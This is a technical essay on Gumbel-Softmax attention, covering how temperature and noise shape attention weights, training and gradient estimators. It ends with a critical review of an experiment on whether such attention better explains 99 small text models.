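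With δ = 5.7 and 4,000 tokens, the inequality limits the largest weight to about 0.07 at τ = 1 and about 0.31 at τ = 0.8. With ten times as many tokens, both limits are a tenth as large. Lowering τ to 0.8 raises the limit by the same factor, roughly four, at every length, so the weights still flatten as the number of tokens grows, but they do so at greater lengths.

The theorem does not apply to Gumbel noise because the noisy scores have no upper bound. The highest of n Gumbel samples grows on average like log n, so its exponential at temperature τ grows like n^(1/τ). When τ is below one, this largest term grows as fast as the sum of all n terms.

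But the noise doesn't restore the softmax's lost ability to put most of the weight on the right position. Suppose that one of 100 positions has a score of 1 and the others have a score of 0. The ordinary softmax gives the higher-scoring position a weight of 0.027, and the tempered softmax at 0.8 gives it 0.034. Gumbel-Softmax draws are much more peaked, with an average sum of squared weights still near 0.28, but the higher-scoring position gets the largest weight in only 2.7% of them. In the rest, the darkest word on the heat map is one of the 99 with the lower score.

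When the scores are bounded, the peak lands on each position with a probability equal to its softmax weight, as in the Gumbel-max trick, so equal scores make every position equally likely. In very long texts, the sizes of the peaks don't depend on the scores. This follows from the same calculation as before, because adding a constant to a few of many exponential-tailed random numbers changes which ones are likely to be large but not how the largest compare with one another. So if a draw has one weight of 0.7, we can infer almost nothing from that weight about how strongly the layer preferred that word.

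### Making attention sharper without noise

A softmax without noise can stay peaked on long inputs if the temperature falls as the input grows. In the example with 100 positions, the higher-scoring position gets half the total weight when exp(1/τ) = 99, which means τ = 0.22. With 10,000 positions, getting half the weight requires τ = 0.11. In general, the temperature has to fall in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of positions.

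Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, report that two earlier groups tried temperatures of this kind in transformers and found that they can help models handle longer inputs. Their own results concern a stricter goal, making soft attention imitate hard attention so closely that the rest of the network gives the same results. Their version of hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or divides it equally among tied positions. They prove that a softmax can imitate it at a temperature not much lower than the gap between the highest score and the next lower score. If that gap shrinks as inputs get longer, the temperature has to shrink too.

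Dividing the scores by a lower temperature can only amplify differences they already have, whereas Gumbel noise can create new ones. Weights from the tempered softmax are therefore safer to read as an explanation than weights from Gumbel-Softmax.

Lowering the temperature can amplify a mistake. Veličković and colleagues warn against setting the temperature of a trained transformer to zero. In their experiment with sets, the wrong item could get the highest score on inputs larger than those in training, and a temperature of zero would give that item all the weight. At a moderate temperature, the correct item keeps some influence on the output. They proposed an adaptive temperature, which sharpens the weights while trying to preserve the correct item's influence. More peaked attention therefore does not reliably improve a model's output, let alone explain it.

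### Where 0.8 stands among recommended temperatures

Maddison and colleagues gave the most detailed early advice on choosing a temperature for Gumbel-Softmax, but they were addressing a different problem from Wen and colleagues. Their networks trained with soft weights but had to make discrete choices at test time, and they worried that a network might learn to encode information in precise intermediate weights. For example, a weight of 0.37 could come to mean something different from 0.42, and rounding would erase the difference. In tests with two-option units, high temperatures did produce this problem.

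"The Concrete Distribution" proves that when τ ≤ 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of options, the probability density of the weights has no peak where all the weights are above zero. The network therefore can't make the draws cluster around a particular set of intermediate weights, whatever scores it learns.

The proof rewrites the density so that each weight appears with the exponent τ(n − 1) − 1. When this exponent is zero or negative, the logarithm of the density is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl, so its highest values are at the edges.

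Maddison and colleagues described the bound as conservative, and their own experiments support this. They tuned the temperature on networks that model images of handwritten digits:

| Options | Bound, 1/(n − 1) | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 2/3 |

With four options, the best temperature was three times the bound, and with eight it was nearly five times. They explained that the distribution becomes more peaked as the number of options grows, so higher temperatures work and are usually necessary. In the calculation for equal scores, the draws also become much more peaked relative to equal weights as positions are added. Their sum of squares falls from 0.70 with two positions to 0.28 with 100, but the sum for equal weights falls much further, from 0.50 to 0.01.

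The best single temperature across all three sizes was 2/3, and Maddison and colleagues recommended starting near there and experimenting. Wen and colleagues used 0.8, which is close to 2/3 and between the two best values in the table. A temperature of 0.8 satisfies the bound only when there are two positions. For a text of 100 words, the bound would be about 0.01, and at that temperature nearly every draw would put almost all its weight on a single word.

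This doesn't make 0.8 too high for an attention layer. A text classifier that uses soft weights in both training and testing never rounds them, so it doesn't need the bound's protection. But the image experiments provide little support for 0.8 in particular. They involved at most eight options, whereas a film review can have well over a hundred words, and Maddison and colleagues chose the temperatures that gave the best models of the images, without considering whether the weights were interpretable.

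For long texts, the limit, 1 − τ, is a better guide to how a single draw will look. It corresponds to about ten equal weights at τ = 0.9, five at 0.8, three at 2/3 and two at 0.5. A designer who leaves the noise on can use it to choose how peaked the heat maps will be, but not which words they will highlight.

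## How training responds to the noise and the temperature

The calculations so far kept the scores fixed, but training changes them in ways that depend on the temperature and the noise. A network can cancel a fixed temperature by rescaling its scores, but it can't cancel the noise completely because the noise always has the same size. So if a Gumbel-Softmax layer learns more informative weights than an ordinary attention layer, the noise is a more likely cause than the temperature.

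### A network can undo a fixed temperature

The last step of the additive formula multiplies a vector u by the learned weights w to give the score w·u. Suppose one layer uses an ordinary softmax and has learned w, while another divides its scores by 0.8 and has learned 0.8w. The two factors cancel:

softmax(0.8 w·u / 0.8) = softmax(w·u)

On any given text, the two layers produce the same attention weights. Rescaling also works for the deep formula and for the dot-product formula without a query, because both end in learned weights. The dot-product formula with a query has no learned weights to rescale, so the encoder would have to change the size of its vectors instead. An LSTM encoder can do this only to a limited extent, because its outputs stay between −1 and 1.

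Apart from that case, dividing by a fixed temperature doesn't let an attention layer compute anything new and can only change which weights training arrives at. Let v be the last scoring weights in a layer with temperature τ, so that w = v/τ are the equivalent weights in an ordinary layer. The division multiplies the gradient for v by 1/τ, and a change in v changes w by 1/τ times as much. One step of plain gradient descent therefore moves w by 1/τ² times as much as in the ordinary layer, which is 1.56 times at τ = 0.8. With Adam, a common optimiser that takes steps of roughly the same size however large the gradient is, the factor is 1/τ, or 1.25.

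If both layers start from the same random weights, the score gaps start out 1.25 times as wide in the tempered layer. Weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights, has less effect on that layer because the same attention weights carry a 36% smaller penalty at a temperature of 0.8. Early stopping can also matter, since the scores in the tempered layer may have moved further apart by the time training ends. A designer could get much the same results by changing the learning rate, starting size and penalty for w.

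Most of the evidence on how temperature affects training comes from the softmax at the output of a classifier. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) also found that the effective learning rate rises as the temperature falls, and that low temperatures concentrate the updates on the wrong classes that are hardest to rule out. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers and a film-review classifier. Performance on new data depended strongly on the temperature but only weakly on the initial size of the scores. They attributed the effect to how training proceeded, not to how confident the models were.

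*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) found that networks that started with smaller output scores, as they would at a higher temperature, developed more compressed internal representations and did worse on data unlike their training data, even when their ordinary accuracy was similar. So temperature can affect what a network learns even though the network could in principle cancel it. But this effect may not carry over to an attention softmax, which sits in the middle of a network, or to a temperature change as small as 1 to 0.8.

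### Why noise rewards wide gaps

With noise, the same rescaling leaves something behind:

softmax((0.8 w·u + g) / 0.8) = softmax(w·u + 1.25g)

The temperature no longer affects the scores, but the noise is now 1.25 times as large. To make the noise matter less, training has to increase the gaps between scores.

The film review "the plot was dull" shows how strong this incentive can be. Training reduces the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. With ordinary softmax weights, the loss for this review is 0.13. If the layer adds noise and rounds each draw to a single position, the average loss is 0.25, because the layer sometimes picks a word that contains little evidence. Raising the score of "dull" from 2 to 4 reduces the loss to 0.06 without noise and to 0.09 with it. These are reductions of 0.07 and 0.16, so the noise roughly doubles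 the benefit of a wider gap. Soft draws vary less than rounded ones, so their effect is weaker.

For rounded draws, the gradient of the average loss has a simple form:

∂ℓ̄/∂sᵢ = aᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

Here aᵢ is the softmax weight of position i, ℓᵢ is the loss when the layer picks that position, and ℓ̄ is the average loss. Training raises the scores of positions that give a lower loss than average and lowers the others. If all positions give the same loss, every derivative is zero and no gap develops.

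This is the best case for Gumbel-Softmax attention as an explanation. Only a position that matters to the prediction would score well above the others, and the order of the scores would reflect how useful each position is. The layer picks a position reliably only if the gaps are large. To be picked 99% of the time, a position must score 4.6 higher than a single other position, or 9.2 higher than each of 99 others with equal scores. An additive layer needs large scoring weights to produce such gaps, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

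Noise may also help a network find the right position in the first place. The blog post *Gumbel Softmax* asks whether a temperature alone would work as well and suggests, as a conjecture rather than a finding, that the noise prevents training from settling too early. Suppose a network attends to a reasonably useful object in an image, but another object would be better. Ordinary training may strengthen the first choice, while random draws keep giving the better object a chance.

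At a lower temperature, a position needs a smaller lead in score to receive most of the weight in a soft draw. To average 90% of the weight against one rival, it needs a lead of about 3.2 at τ = 1, but only 2.2 as τ approaches zero. Huijben and colleagues describe this effect in text-generating networks, where a high temperature pushes the network to learn sharper scores that offset the blurring. Lowering the temperature therefore partly works against getting the network to learn wide gaps between scores.

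The network can also reduce the harm from noise without widening any gap. Suppose the encoder in the film example makes θ·h equal −3 at all four positions. The loss is then 0.05 whichever word the layer picks, lower than the 0.09 from the wider gap. The attention weights would then explain nothing about the prediction. A BiLSTM could learn this because it can carry information from "dull" to every other position, but an MLP encoder could not, because it gives "the" the same hidden state in every review. Noise should therefore improve explanations more reliably when the encoder processes each word separately.

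### Bias and variance in the gradient

Computing the exact gradient for rounded draws requires the loss for every position. This takes little compute for the film classifier, which has only a small output layer after the attention. But Wang and Bui (2026) point out in *Beyond ReinMax* that it is impractical when a large network follows the choice, because that network must run once for each option. Gumbel-Softmax instead estimates the gradient from a single soft draw.

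A gradient estimate is biased if its average over many draws differs from the true gradient. It has high variance if it varies widely between draws, so that training needs many steps to average out the variation. The table shows the derivative of the first weight with respect to its own score, for two positions with scores of 1 and 0. The true value for a discrete choice is 0.197.

| | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 | τ = 5 |
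|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the estimates | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.163 | 0.151 | 0.048 |
| Standard deviation | 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

At high temperatures, the gradient estimates vary little between draws but are too small. At low temperatures, they are right on average, but most draws put nearly all the weight on one position, and a small change in the scores then has almost no effect. The gradient comes mostly from the few draws in which the noisy scores are nearly tied, and it is very large in those draws.

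The bias matters only if the network must eventually make discrete choices. Huijben and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased as a gradient for the soft version of the network. A text classifier that uses soft draws in both training and testing is therefore affected by the variance alone, which is only slightly higher at a temperature of 0.8 than at 1.

For networks that do need discrete choices, one remedy is to lower the temperature during training, known as annealing. The early gradients are then steady, and the later ones have less bias. Jang and colleagues used the schedule

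τ = max(0.5, exp(−rt))

where t is the number of training steps and r is 0.0001 or 0.00001. The temperature starts at 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.5 after about 7,000 or 70,000 steps. Annealing isn't always necessary. When their network had to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, a fixed temperature of 1 was enough. In Huijben and colleagues' survey, researchers often fixed the temperature somewhere between 0.1 and 1, while those who annealed it usually started between 1 and 5 and ended between 0.1 and 0.5.

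Huijben and colleagues also suggest that after annealing to a low temperature, sampling at test time gives nearly the same results as removing the noise. This is true only if training has also produced wide gaps between the scores, because temperature doesn't affect which position gets the most weight.

Another remedy is straight-through rounding. This trains the network on the kind of choice it will make after training, but the gradient still comes from the soft draw, so it belongs to a slightly different calculation. According to *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, the resulting bias depends on the difference between the rounded and soft draws and doesn't vanish as the temperature approaches zero. Most draws hardly need rounding at low temperatures, but most of the gradient comes from near-ties, and rounding turns a near-tie such as 0.52 and 0.48 into 1 and 0.

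Rounding helped in some experiments and hurt in others. In Jang and colleagues' model of digit images, the loss was 107.8 with rounding in training and 101.5 without it. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) trained a network to build logical functions from simpler ones. With noise and rounding, it settled early on a poor combination and got stuck at 88.5% accuracy, while soft selection reached 100%. But rounding was essential in *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which converts recorded movements into 512 discrete codes. Without it, the final reconstruction error rose from 0.36 to 0.99 and 323 codes went unused.

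Later estimators are designed to improve the trade-off between bias and variance. Gumbel-Rao averages the gradient over several sets of noise that all produce the same winner, which lowers the variance but takes about three times as long. ReinMax reduces the bias instead. The exact gradient depends on how much the loss changes when the layer picks one option instead of another. Ordinary straight-through estimation estimates this change from the slope at one of the two options, while ReinMax averages the slopes at both. In one of Wang and Bui's measurements, averaging the slopes raised the standard deviation of the gradient from 2.7 to 7.4.

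Wang and Bui combined the two methods as ReinMax-Rao and tested it on models of handwritten digits. When each discrete variable had 64 options, its test loss was 102.8, compared with 103.4 for ReinMax, 106.0 for straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and 113.7 for Gumbel-Rao. The 3% improvement over straight-through Gumbel-Softmax may be worthwhile for hard attention. A layer that uses only soft draws doesn't have the problem these estimators address.

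### Evidence from logic gate networks

*Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent evidence that noise can produce wide gaps. It studies networks whose units are logic gates such as AND and OR. During training, each unit has 16 scores, one for each possible two-input gate, and outputs a softmax-weighted mixture of the gates. After training, each unit keeps only its highest-scoring gate. This makes the final network very fast, but accuracy can drop if many units were still mixing gates.

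Yousefi and colleagues added Gumbel noise to the scores and used straight-through rounding. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, training reached the ordinary network's best accuracy 4.5 times as fast, and the drop in accuracy after training shrank by 98%. They also measured the entropy of each unit's choice. It was still about as high as in an untrained network for 49.81% of the ordinary network's units, but for none of the units trained with noise and rounding.

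Part of this difference may reflect unfinished training, since the ordinary network was still improving at the 48-hour limit. The entropy comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the rounding. Yousefi and colleagues found that noise alone reduced the accuracy drop, and that adding rounding reduced it further but slowed training slightly. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) eliminates the drop by always using the highest-scoring gate in the forward pass, so the network runs the same way during training as it does afterward. Eliminating the drop therefore doesn't require noise, though noise may still help units settle on a gate.

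To explain the benefit of noise, Yousefi and colleagues derived an approximation for the average loss J when the scores s are noisy:

J(s) ≈ L(s/τ) + (π²/12τ²) · tr(H)

L is the loss without noise. H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the divided scores, and its trace, tr(H), measures how sharply the loss curves. The factor π²/12 is half the variance of a Gumbel number. On this account, noise penalises curvature and so favours scores that can change a little without affecting the loss. Training can reach such scores by putting one far ahead of the rest, where small changes hardly affect the softmax, or by making all the options equivalent, as in the film example.

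The formula gives curvature more influence at low temperatures, and the measured trace did fall as τ fell. But the approximation has an error that grows like 1/τ³, so it is least accurate at exactly those temperatures. In practice, the temperature affected the speed of training more than the final result:

| | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
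| Best accuracy | 54.7% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 49.0% |
| Training steps to come within 1% of it | 972,000 | 632,000 | 440,000 | 530,000 | 918,000 | 1,342,000 |

If attention layers behave similarly, 0.8 is a reasonable setting but not a special one. The comparison is imperfect because a logic gate unit has the same 16 scores for every image, while an attention layer computes new scores for every text. A firm choice may also not be the best one. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that keeping each unit's most probable gate ignores how that gate affects the network's performance on the task. The same objection applies to attention weights.

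### A word-sense model whose attention stayed flat

Noise does not always lead to wide gaps. *Which Evaluations Uncover Sense Representations that Actually Make Sense?* (Guo, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that learns three vectors for each word, intended to represent different senses. For "bond", the senses could be a financial asset, a chemical link and the fictional spy. The model scores each sense by taking the dot product of its vector with the average of the surrounding words' vectors. A Gumbel-Softmax at τ = 0.5 turns the three scores into attention weights, and training adjusts all the vectors so that the chosen sense predicts the surrounding words well.

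The scores remained small compared with the noise, so the noise largely determined which sense won. Individual draws could still be very uneven, but the learned preferences behind them were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues solved this by multiplying the noise by a factor β:

softmax((s + βg)/τ)

They chose β = 0.4 by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 on a word-similarity test. For another version, they removed duplicate senses, a little more than one per word on average, and retrained the model.

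To test whether the senses were meaningful to people, they took 50 nouns with five sentences each. Crowdworkers saw a sentence and three groups of ten words, each group describing one of the model's senses, and picked the group that fitted best. The model's choice counted as correct if at least two of three workers picked the same sense. The table also gives two rank correlations with human ratings of word similarity, multiplied by 100. One compares only the most probable sense of each word, and the other averages over all senses.

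| | Agreement with people | Probability given to people's choice | Similarity, most probable senses | Similarity, all senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention, no noise | – | – | 55.1 | 67.8 |
| Full noise | 33.8% | 0.33 | 68.2 | 68.3 |
| Noise × 0.4 | 50.0% | 0.48 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Noise × 0.4, duplicates removed | 75.2% | 0.67 | 67.0 | 69.5 |

With full noise, the model gave the sense people chose a probability of 0.33, the same as three equal weights would give. Reducing the noise raised this probability considerably. Removing duplicates raised it even more, but probably in part because the test became easier. Where a word had fewer than three senses left, Guo and colleagues filled the gaps with words close to random vectors, which people could presumably rule out easily.

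The word-similarity tests did not detect the failure. The model with full noise had the best result of all the models when only the most probable senses counted, and it beat soft attention on both measures. This is probably because, when a word's three vectors are nearly the same, each works like an ordinary word vector and picking the wrong one does no harm. Guo and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of test complement each other. They did not include soft attention in the human test, so their results don't show whether noise made the senses clearer than an ordinary softmax would have.

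Training couldn't widen the gaps simply by scaling up the scores, because the model has no separate scoring weights and the same vectors have to produce the scores and predict the surrounding words. Guo and colleagues attribute the small scores to limited numerical precision and to a training function that flattens out. Small gaps may also have sustained themselves. If noise picks the sense, each vector learns from a random third of the word's uses, and the three become alike. Which one is picked then makes little difference, so by the gradient formula above there is almost no pressure for a gap to develop.

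Multiplying the noise by β changes a position's chance of winning to softmax(s/β), as Huijben and colleagues derive. With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, multiplying the noise by 0.4 raises the top position's chance from 0.67 to 0.92, just as multiplying the scores by 2.5 would. Lowering τ can't do this, because τ doesn't affect which position wins. *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics* (2025) also treats the size of the noise and the temperature as separate settings.

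Guo and colleagues' successful version is also equivalent to one with full noise, scores 2.5 times as large and a *higher* temperature:

softmax((s + 0.4g)/0.5) = softmax((2.5s + g)/1.25)

Noise alone produces flatter draws at an effective temperature of 1.25 than at 0.5. The improvement therefore came from giving the learned scores more influence over the choice, not from sharper weights.

A similar failure could occur in a text classifier with Gumbel-Softmax attention if the learned scores differ by much less than the noise's standard deviation of 1.28. The additive and deep formulas are less likely to fail this way because they have separate scoring weights that can grow during training. The dot-product formula with a query is closer to Guo and colleagues' model because its scores depend directly on the encoder's vectors.

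## The experiment on 99 text models

Wen and colleagues tried Gumbel-Softmax with all three scoring formulas on classification, question answering and inference. The correlation between attention weights and mutual information rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models. This is the main evidence that Gumbel-Softmax attention explains a text model better, but it doesn't show how large the improvement was or whether the noise or the temperature caused it.

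### Models and datasets

Wen and colleagues presented the experiment in 2022 at All Things Attention, a NeurIPS workshop. They combined three encoders (BiLSTM, convolutional network and MLP) with the three scoring formulas and trained each of the nine designs on 11 datasets. The datasets and most of the code came from Jain and Wallace. The accuracies below are for the BiLSTM with additive attention and an ordinary softmax.

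| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Test texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Positive or negative sentence from a film review | 19 | 1,725 | 0.82 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 179 | 4,356 | 0.90 |
| ADR Tweets | Does a tweet mention a drug's side effect? | 20 | 4,123 | 0.86 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 115 | 334 | 0.92 |
| AG News | World or business news | 36 | 3,800 | 0.96 |
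| Diabetes | Does a hospital note indicate diabetes? | 1,858 | 1,614 | 0.89 |
| Anaemia | Chronic or acute | 2,188 | 1,262 | 0.91 |
| bAbI 1, 2 and 3 | Questions that require one, two or three facts from a short text | 8, 67, 421 | 1,000 each | 0.98, 0.74, 0.57 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 14 | 9,824 | 0.78 |

The networks were small. The BiLSTM had 128 hidden units in each direction, the MLP had one layer of 128, and the convolutional network combined windows of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 15 words. Training used the Adam optimiser and stopped at the best result on a validation set. The weight decay was only 0.00001, so it probably did little to keep the scoring weights from growing.

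Some of these models perform too poorly to be good subjects for explanation. On the tweets, a program that always answered "no" would be right 88% of the time, slightly more often than the trained model. Accuracy was also low on the third bAbI task, and Wen and colleagues note that the other two encoders did much worse than the BiLSTM on question answering. A model can still have a high correlation when its answers are wrong, because the mutual information relates hidden states to the model's own output, not to the correct answer.

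On other datasets, the model hardly needs attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter tested equal attention weights, the F1 score fell by 0.009 on SST, 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups, and less on AG News. For this reason, they dropped 20 Newsgroups and AG News from their later tests, and they called SST borderline. These three datasets account for 27 of the 99 models.

### From attention weights to a correlation

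Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether the positions with the most attention also have the hidden states that reveal most about the output. They measured this in five steps:

1. Rank the positions in each test text by attention weight.
2. Pool the hidden states that have the same rank in different texts.
3. Sort each pool into 50 to 200 clusters of similar vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method.
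4. Estimate the mutual information between cluster and output. For two-way classification, they sorted the outputs into five clusters as well. For the other tasks, they used the predicted answer.
5. Calculate a weighted rank correlation between the mean attention weight at each rank and the mutual information at that rank.

The procedure gives one correlation per trained model, unlike Jain and Wallace's tests, which gave one per text. The ranking comes from the weights, so the mean weights always fall from one rank to the next. The correlation depends only on whether mutual information falls in the same order.

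Texts differ in length, so Wen and colleagues compared only the top k ranks. They set k to the 10th percentile of text length or to the largest rank that kept at least 80% of the weights above 0.00001, whichever was smaller. They reasoned that a position with a tiny weight receives almost no gradient in training and is unlikely to become informative. With this cutoff, more peaked attention can shorten the list of ranks.

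The correlation counts errors near the top of the ranking more heavily. Suppose there are four ranks, with mean weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the only error is that the second rank has more mutual information than the first. Five of the six pairs agree, so the ordinary Kendall coefficient is 0.67. It is also 0.67 if the only error is between the third and fourth ranks. If each pair instead counts in proportion to the product of its two weights, the coefficient is 0.06 for the error at the top and 0.95 for the error at the bottom. Using the sum instead of the product gives 0.47 and 0.87. Wen and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

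### Correlations with an ordinary softmax

The table shows the average correlations over all 11 datasets and ten runs. The MLP values are approximate because they were calculated by subtraction from the published averages.

| | Additive | Deep | Dot-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.92 | 0.80 | – |
| Convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.83 | – |
| MLP | about 0.60 | about 0.59 | – |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

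Additive and deep attention gave similar results on most classification datasets. Correlations were lower for question answering and inference, especially with the MLP encoder. Dot-product attention did much worse than the other two formulas on every dataset with every encoder. But Jain and Wallace found generally comparable results for additive and dot-product attention when they compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. The poor results for dot-product attention may therefore be specific to mutual information or to how Wen and colleagues trained it.

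The encoders also rank differently in the two studies. In Jain and Wallace's tests, the correlation with leave-one-out scores was about 0.375 higher for an encoder that handles each word separately than for a BiLSTM. In the table above, the BiLSTM with additive attention scores about 0.3 higher than the MLP.

These results are compatible because gradients and leave-one-out scores measure the importance of words, while Wen and colleagues measured only the hidden states, a limitation they acknowledge. A BiLSTM can gather information from a whole sentence into one hidden state. If the attention layer gives a high weight to that state, the correlation with mutual information is high even though the word at that position may matter little.

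### Fixing the weights or the hidden states

The correlation for the BiLSTM with additive attention may be high because the attention layer learns to find informative hidden states, or because the encoder learns to put information where the weights are large. To find out, Wen and colleagues kept the hidden states fixed and trained the attention layer from scratch. Separately, they kept the attention weights fixed and trained the encoder and output layer from scratch.

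The table shows how each change affected the correlation. The last column gives the results of a further test with rival models, described below, which covered only the classification datasets.

| Dataset | Hidden states fixed | Attention weights fixed | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | +0.02 | −0.71 | −0.04 |
| IMDB | +0.01 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| ADR Tweets | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups | +0.07 | −1.32 | −0.09 |
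| AG News | +0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| Diabetes | +0.01 | −1.23 | −0.05 |
| Anaemia | +0.01 | −0.97 | −0.02 |
| bAbI 1 | +0.02 | −1.70 | – |
| bAbI 2 | +0.06 | −1.22 | – |
| bAbI 3 | 0.00 | −0.66 | – |
| SNLI | +0.05 | −0.07 | – |

With fixed hidden states, a new attention layer tracked mutual information at least as well as the original. The average rise was 0.03, close to the average difference of 0.02 that Wen and colleagues found between runs of the same design.

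With fixed attention weights, the average correlation fell by 0.83 from 0.92, so it must have ended up around 0.1. On four datasets it fell by more than 1 and so became negative. The exception was SNLI, where it hardly changed.

Wen and colleagues concluded that additive attention actively learns to give larger weights to more informative hidden states, and the first column of results supports this. They also concluded that the BiLSTM contributes nothing to the correlation. This is harder to accept because the fixed hidden states presumably came from a trained model, whose encoder might already have concentrated information at a few positions. The new attention layer would then only have had to find those positions.

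The test with fixed weights is also hard to interpret because its description is ambiguous. Wen and colleagues wanted to see whether information would move to the positions with high weights, which requires unequal weights. But they describe the weights as "forced to a constant", which could mean that all the weights were equal. In that case, their ranks would depend only on how the software orders ties, and a low correlation would be unsurprising.

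### Rival models with different attention weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained whole rival models that gave the same predictions as an original model with different attention weights. Wen and colleagues repeated this for the BiLSTM with additive attention. For each text, the rival's training reduces the quantity

TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ · KL(a′ ‖ a)

where ŷ′ and a′ are the rival's prediction and attention weights, and ŷ and a are the original's. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of predicted probabilities. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σᵢ a′ᵢ ln(a′ᵢ/aᵢ), which grows as the attention weights move apart. The number λ, between 0.0002 and 0.0008 here, determines how much training rewards different weights compared with identical predictions.

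The rival models' predictions were close to the originals, with an average distance of at most 0.037 on every dataset. Wen and colleagues then measured how much the attention weights differed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.693. It was 0.664 on AG News, so the two models gave most of their attention to different positions. On the tweets, it was only 0.194. Wiegreffe and Pinter had required an average of at least 0.4 for the rivals they featured, and four of the seven rivals here are below that. For question answering and inference, the method failed to produce different attention weights at all.

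The correlation between attention weights and mutual information fell by only 0.02 to 0.09, which Wen and colleagues took as evidence that attention is robust to manipulation. But on AG News, two models made nearly the same predictions while highlighting mostly different words, even though the weights in both correlated strongly with mutual information. A high correlation is therefore not enough to identify one heat map as the explanation of a prediction.

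The rivals could probably do this because training adjusted the whole network. A BiLSTM copies information between positions, so several hidden states in a text may predict the output about equally well. The rival's attention layer can then differ from the original's and still focus on positions that are just as informative.

### Replacing the softmax

Wen and colleagues found that their models with lower correlations tended to have more even attention weights. They don't report how strong this tendency was, and it doesn't show that even weights cause low correlations. The cause may instead be that many positions are equally informative, in which case making the weights more uneven would not make their order more meaningful.

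The scoring formulas provide weak evidence against a simple causal link. The additive formula had the highest average correlation, even though it is the only one of the three that limits how uneven the weights can be. However, a trained layer may never come near that limit.

To test the link, Wen and colleagues replaced the softmax in all three formulas with the Gumbel-Softmax of Jang and colleagues at a temperature of 0.8. They chose a temperature below one because they expected it to make the weights less even. They seem to have retrained the models, since they write of "models with the Gumbel-Softmax attention layers", but they don't say so outright. The table shows how many models had a correlation at least as high as before.

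| | Additive | Deep | Dot-product | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 20 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 59 of 63 |
| Question answering | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 27 |
| Inference | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 31 of 33 | 28 of 33 | 26 of 33 | 85 of 99 |

Wen and colleagues printed the dot-product total as 25 of 33, but the three entries add up to 26, and the overall total of 85 also requires 26.

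According to the caption, the counts are of models whose correlation "increases", but the text gives them as models whose correlation is "higher or unchanged". According to a footnote, the unchanged models already had a correlation near 1, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. Most were probably models with additive or deep attention, whose correlations were high to begin with. The 20 out of 21 for additive classification may therefore include models whose correlation had no room to increase.

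Even so, unchanged models can't plausibly account for the whole result. The correlation fell in 14 models, so for rises to be no more common than falls, 71 models would have to be unchanged, all starting near 1. Since the average over all 99 was about 0.66, the other 28 would have started at an average of about −0.19. That is hard to reconcile with the consistently low correlations of the dot-product models, which make up a third of the total. The 19 out of 21 for dot-product classification is the most convincing entry in the table, because few of those models can have started near 1.

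Outside classification, the evidence is weaker. If rises and falls were equally likely and there were no ties, at least six of nine inference models would improve about a quarter of the time. For question answering, at least 20 of 27 models would improve only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the models are independent, but nine models trained on the same dataset are not.

Question answering and inference are also the tasks that use a query. A dot-product layer with a query has no separate scoring weights to overcome the noise, so we would expect it to benefit least. Consistent with this, the correlation held steady or rose in 7 of 12 dot-product models on these tasks, compared with 11 of 12 additive ones, though with so few models the difference could be due to chance. The lack of separate scoring weights can't be the whole explanation, because deep attention has them and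 the correlation held steady or rose in only 8 of its 12 models.

### Missing measurements

A rise of 0.01 counts the same as a rise of 0.5, and Wen and colleagues don't report the sizes of the changes. For the BiLSTM with additive attention, the correlation differed by 0.02 on average between training runs, and by up to 0.05 on AG News. Some of the 85 changes may be no larger than these differences. Wen and colleagues averaged the softmax results over ten runs, but don't say how many runs they used for the Gumbel-Softmax models.

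They also don't report accuracy after the swap. Random weights could make a classifier less accurate, and a better explanation may not justify that loss. Even good accuracy would not show that a model attends to the right items. For *Is Attention Interpretation?*, a paper from the same workshop, Haab and colleagues (2022) built artificial datasets in which they knew which items in a set determined its label. Attention often reflected the true importance of the items, but some models classified well while attending to the wrong ones. Haab and colleagues called these cases silent failures and suggested combining several models to reduce the risk.

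Wen and colleagues also publish no measure, such as entropy, of how peaked the weights were before and after the swap, so readers cannot check whether the correlation improved most in the models whose weights became most uneven. They do state that Gumbel-Softmax tends to give more skewed weights, which agrees with the calculations for single draws.

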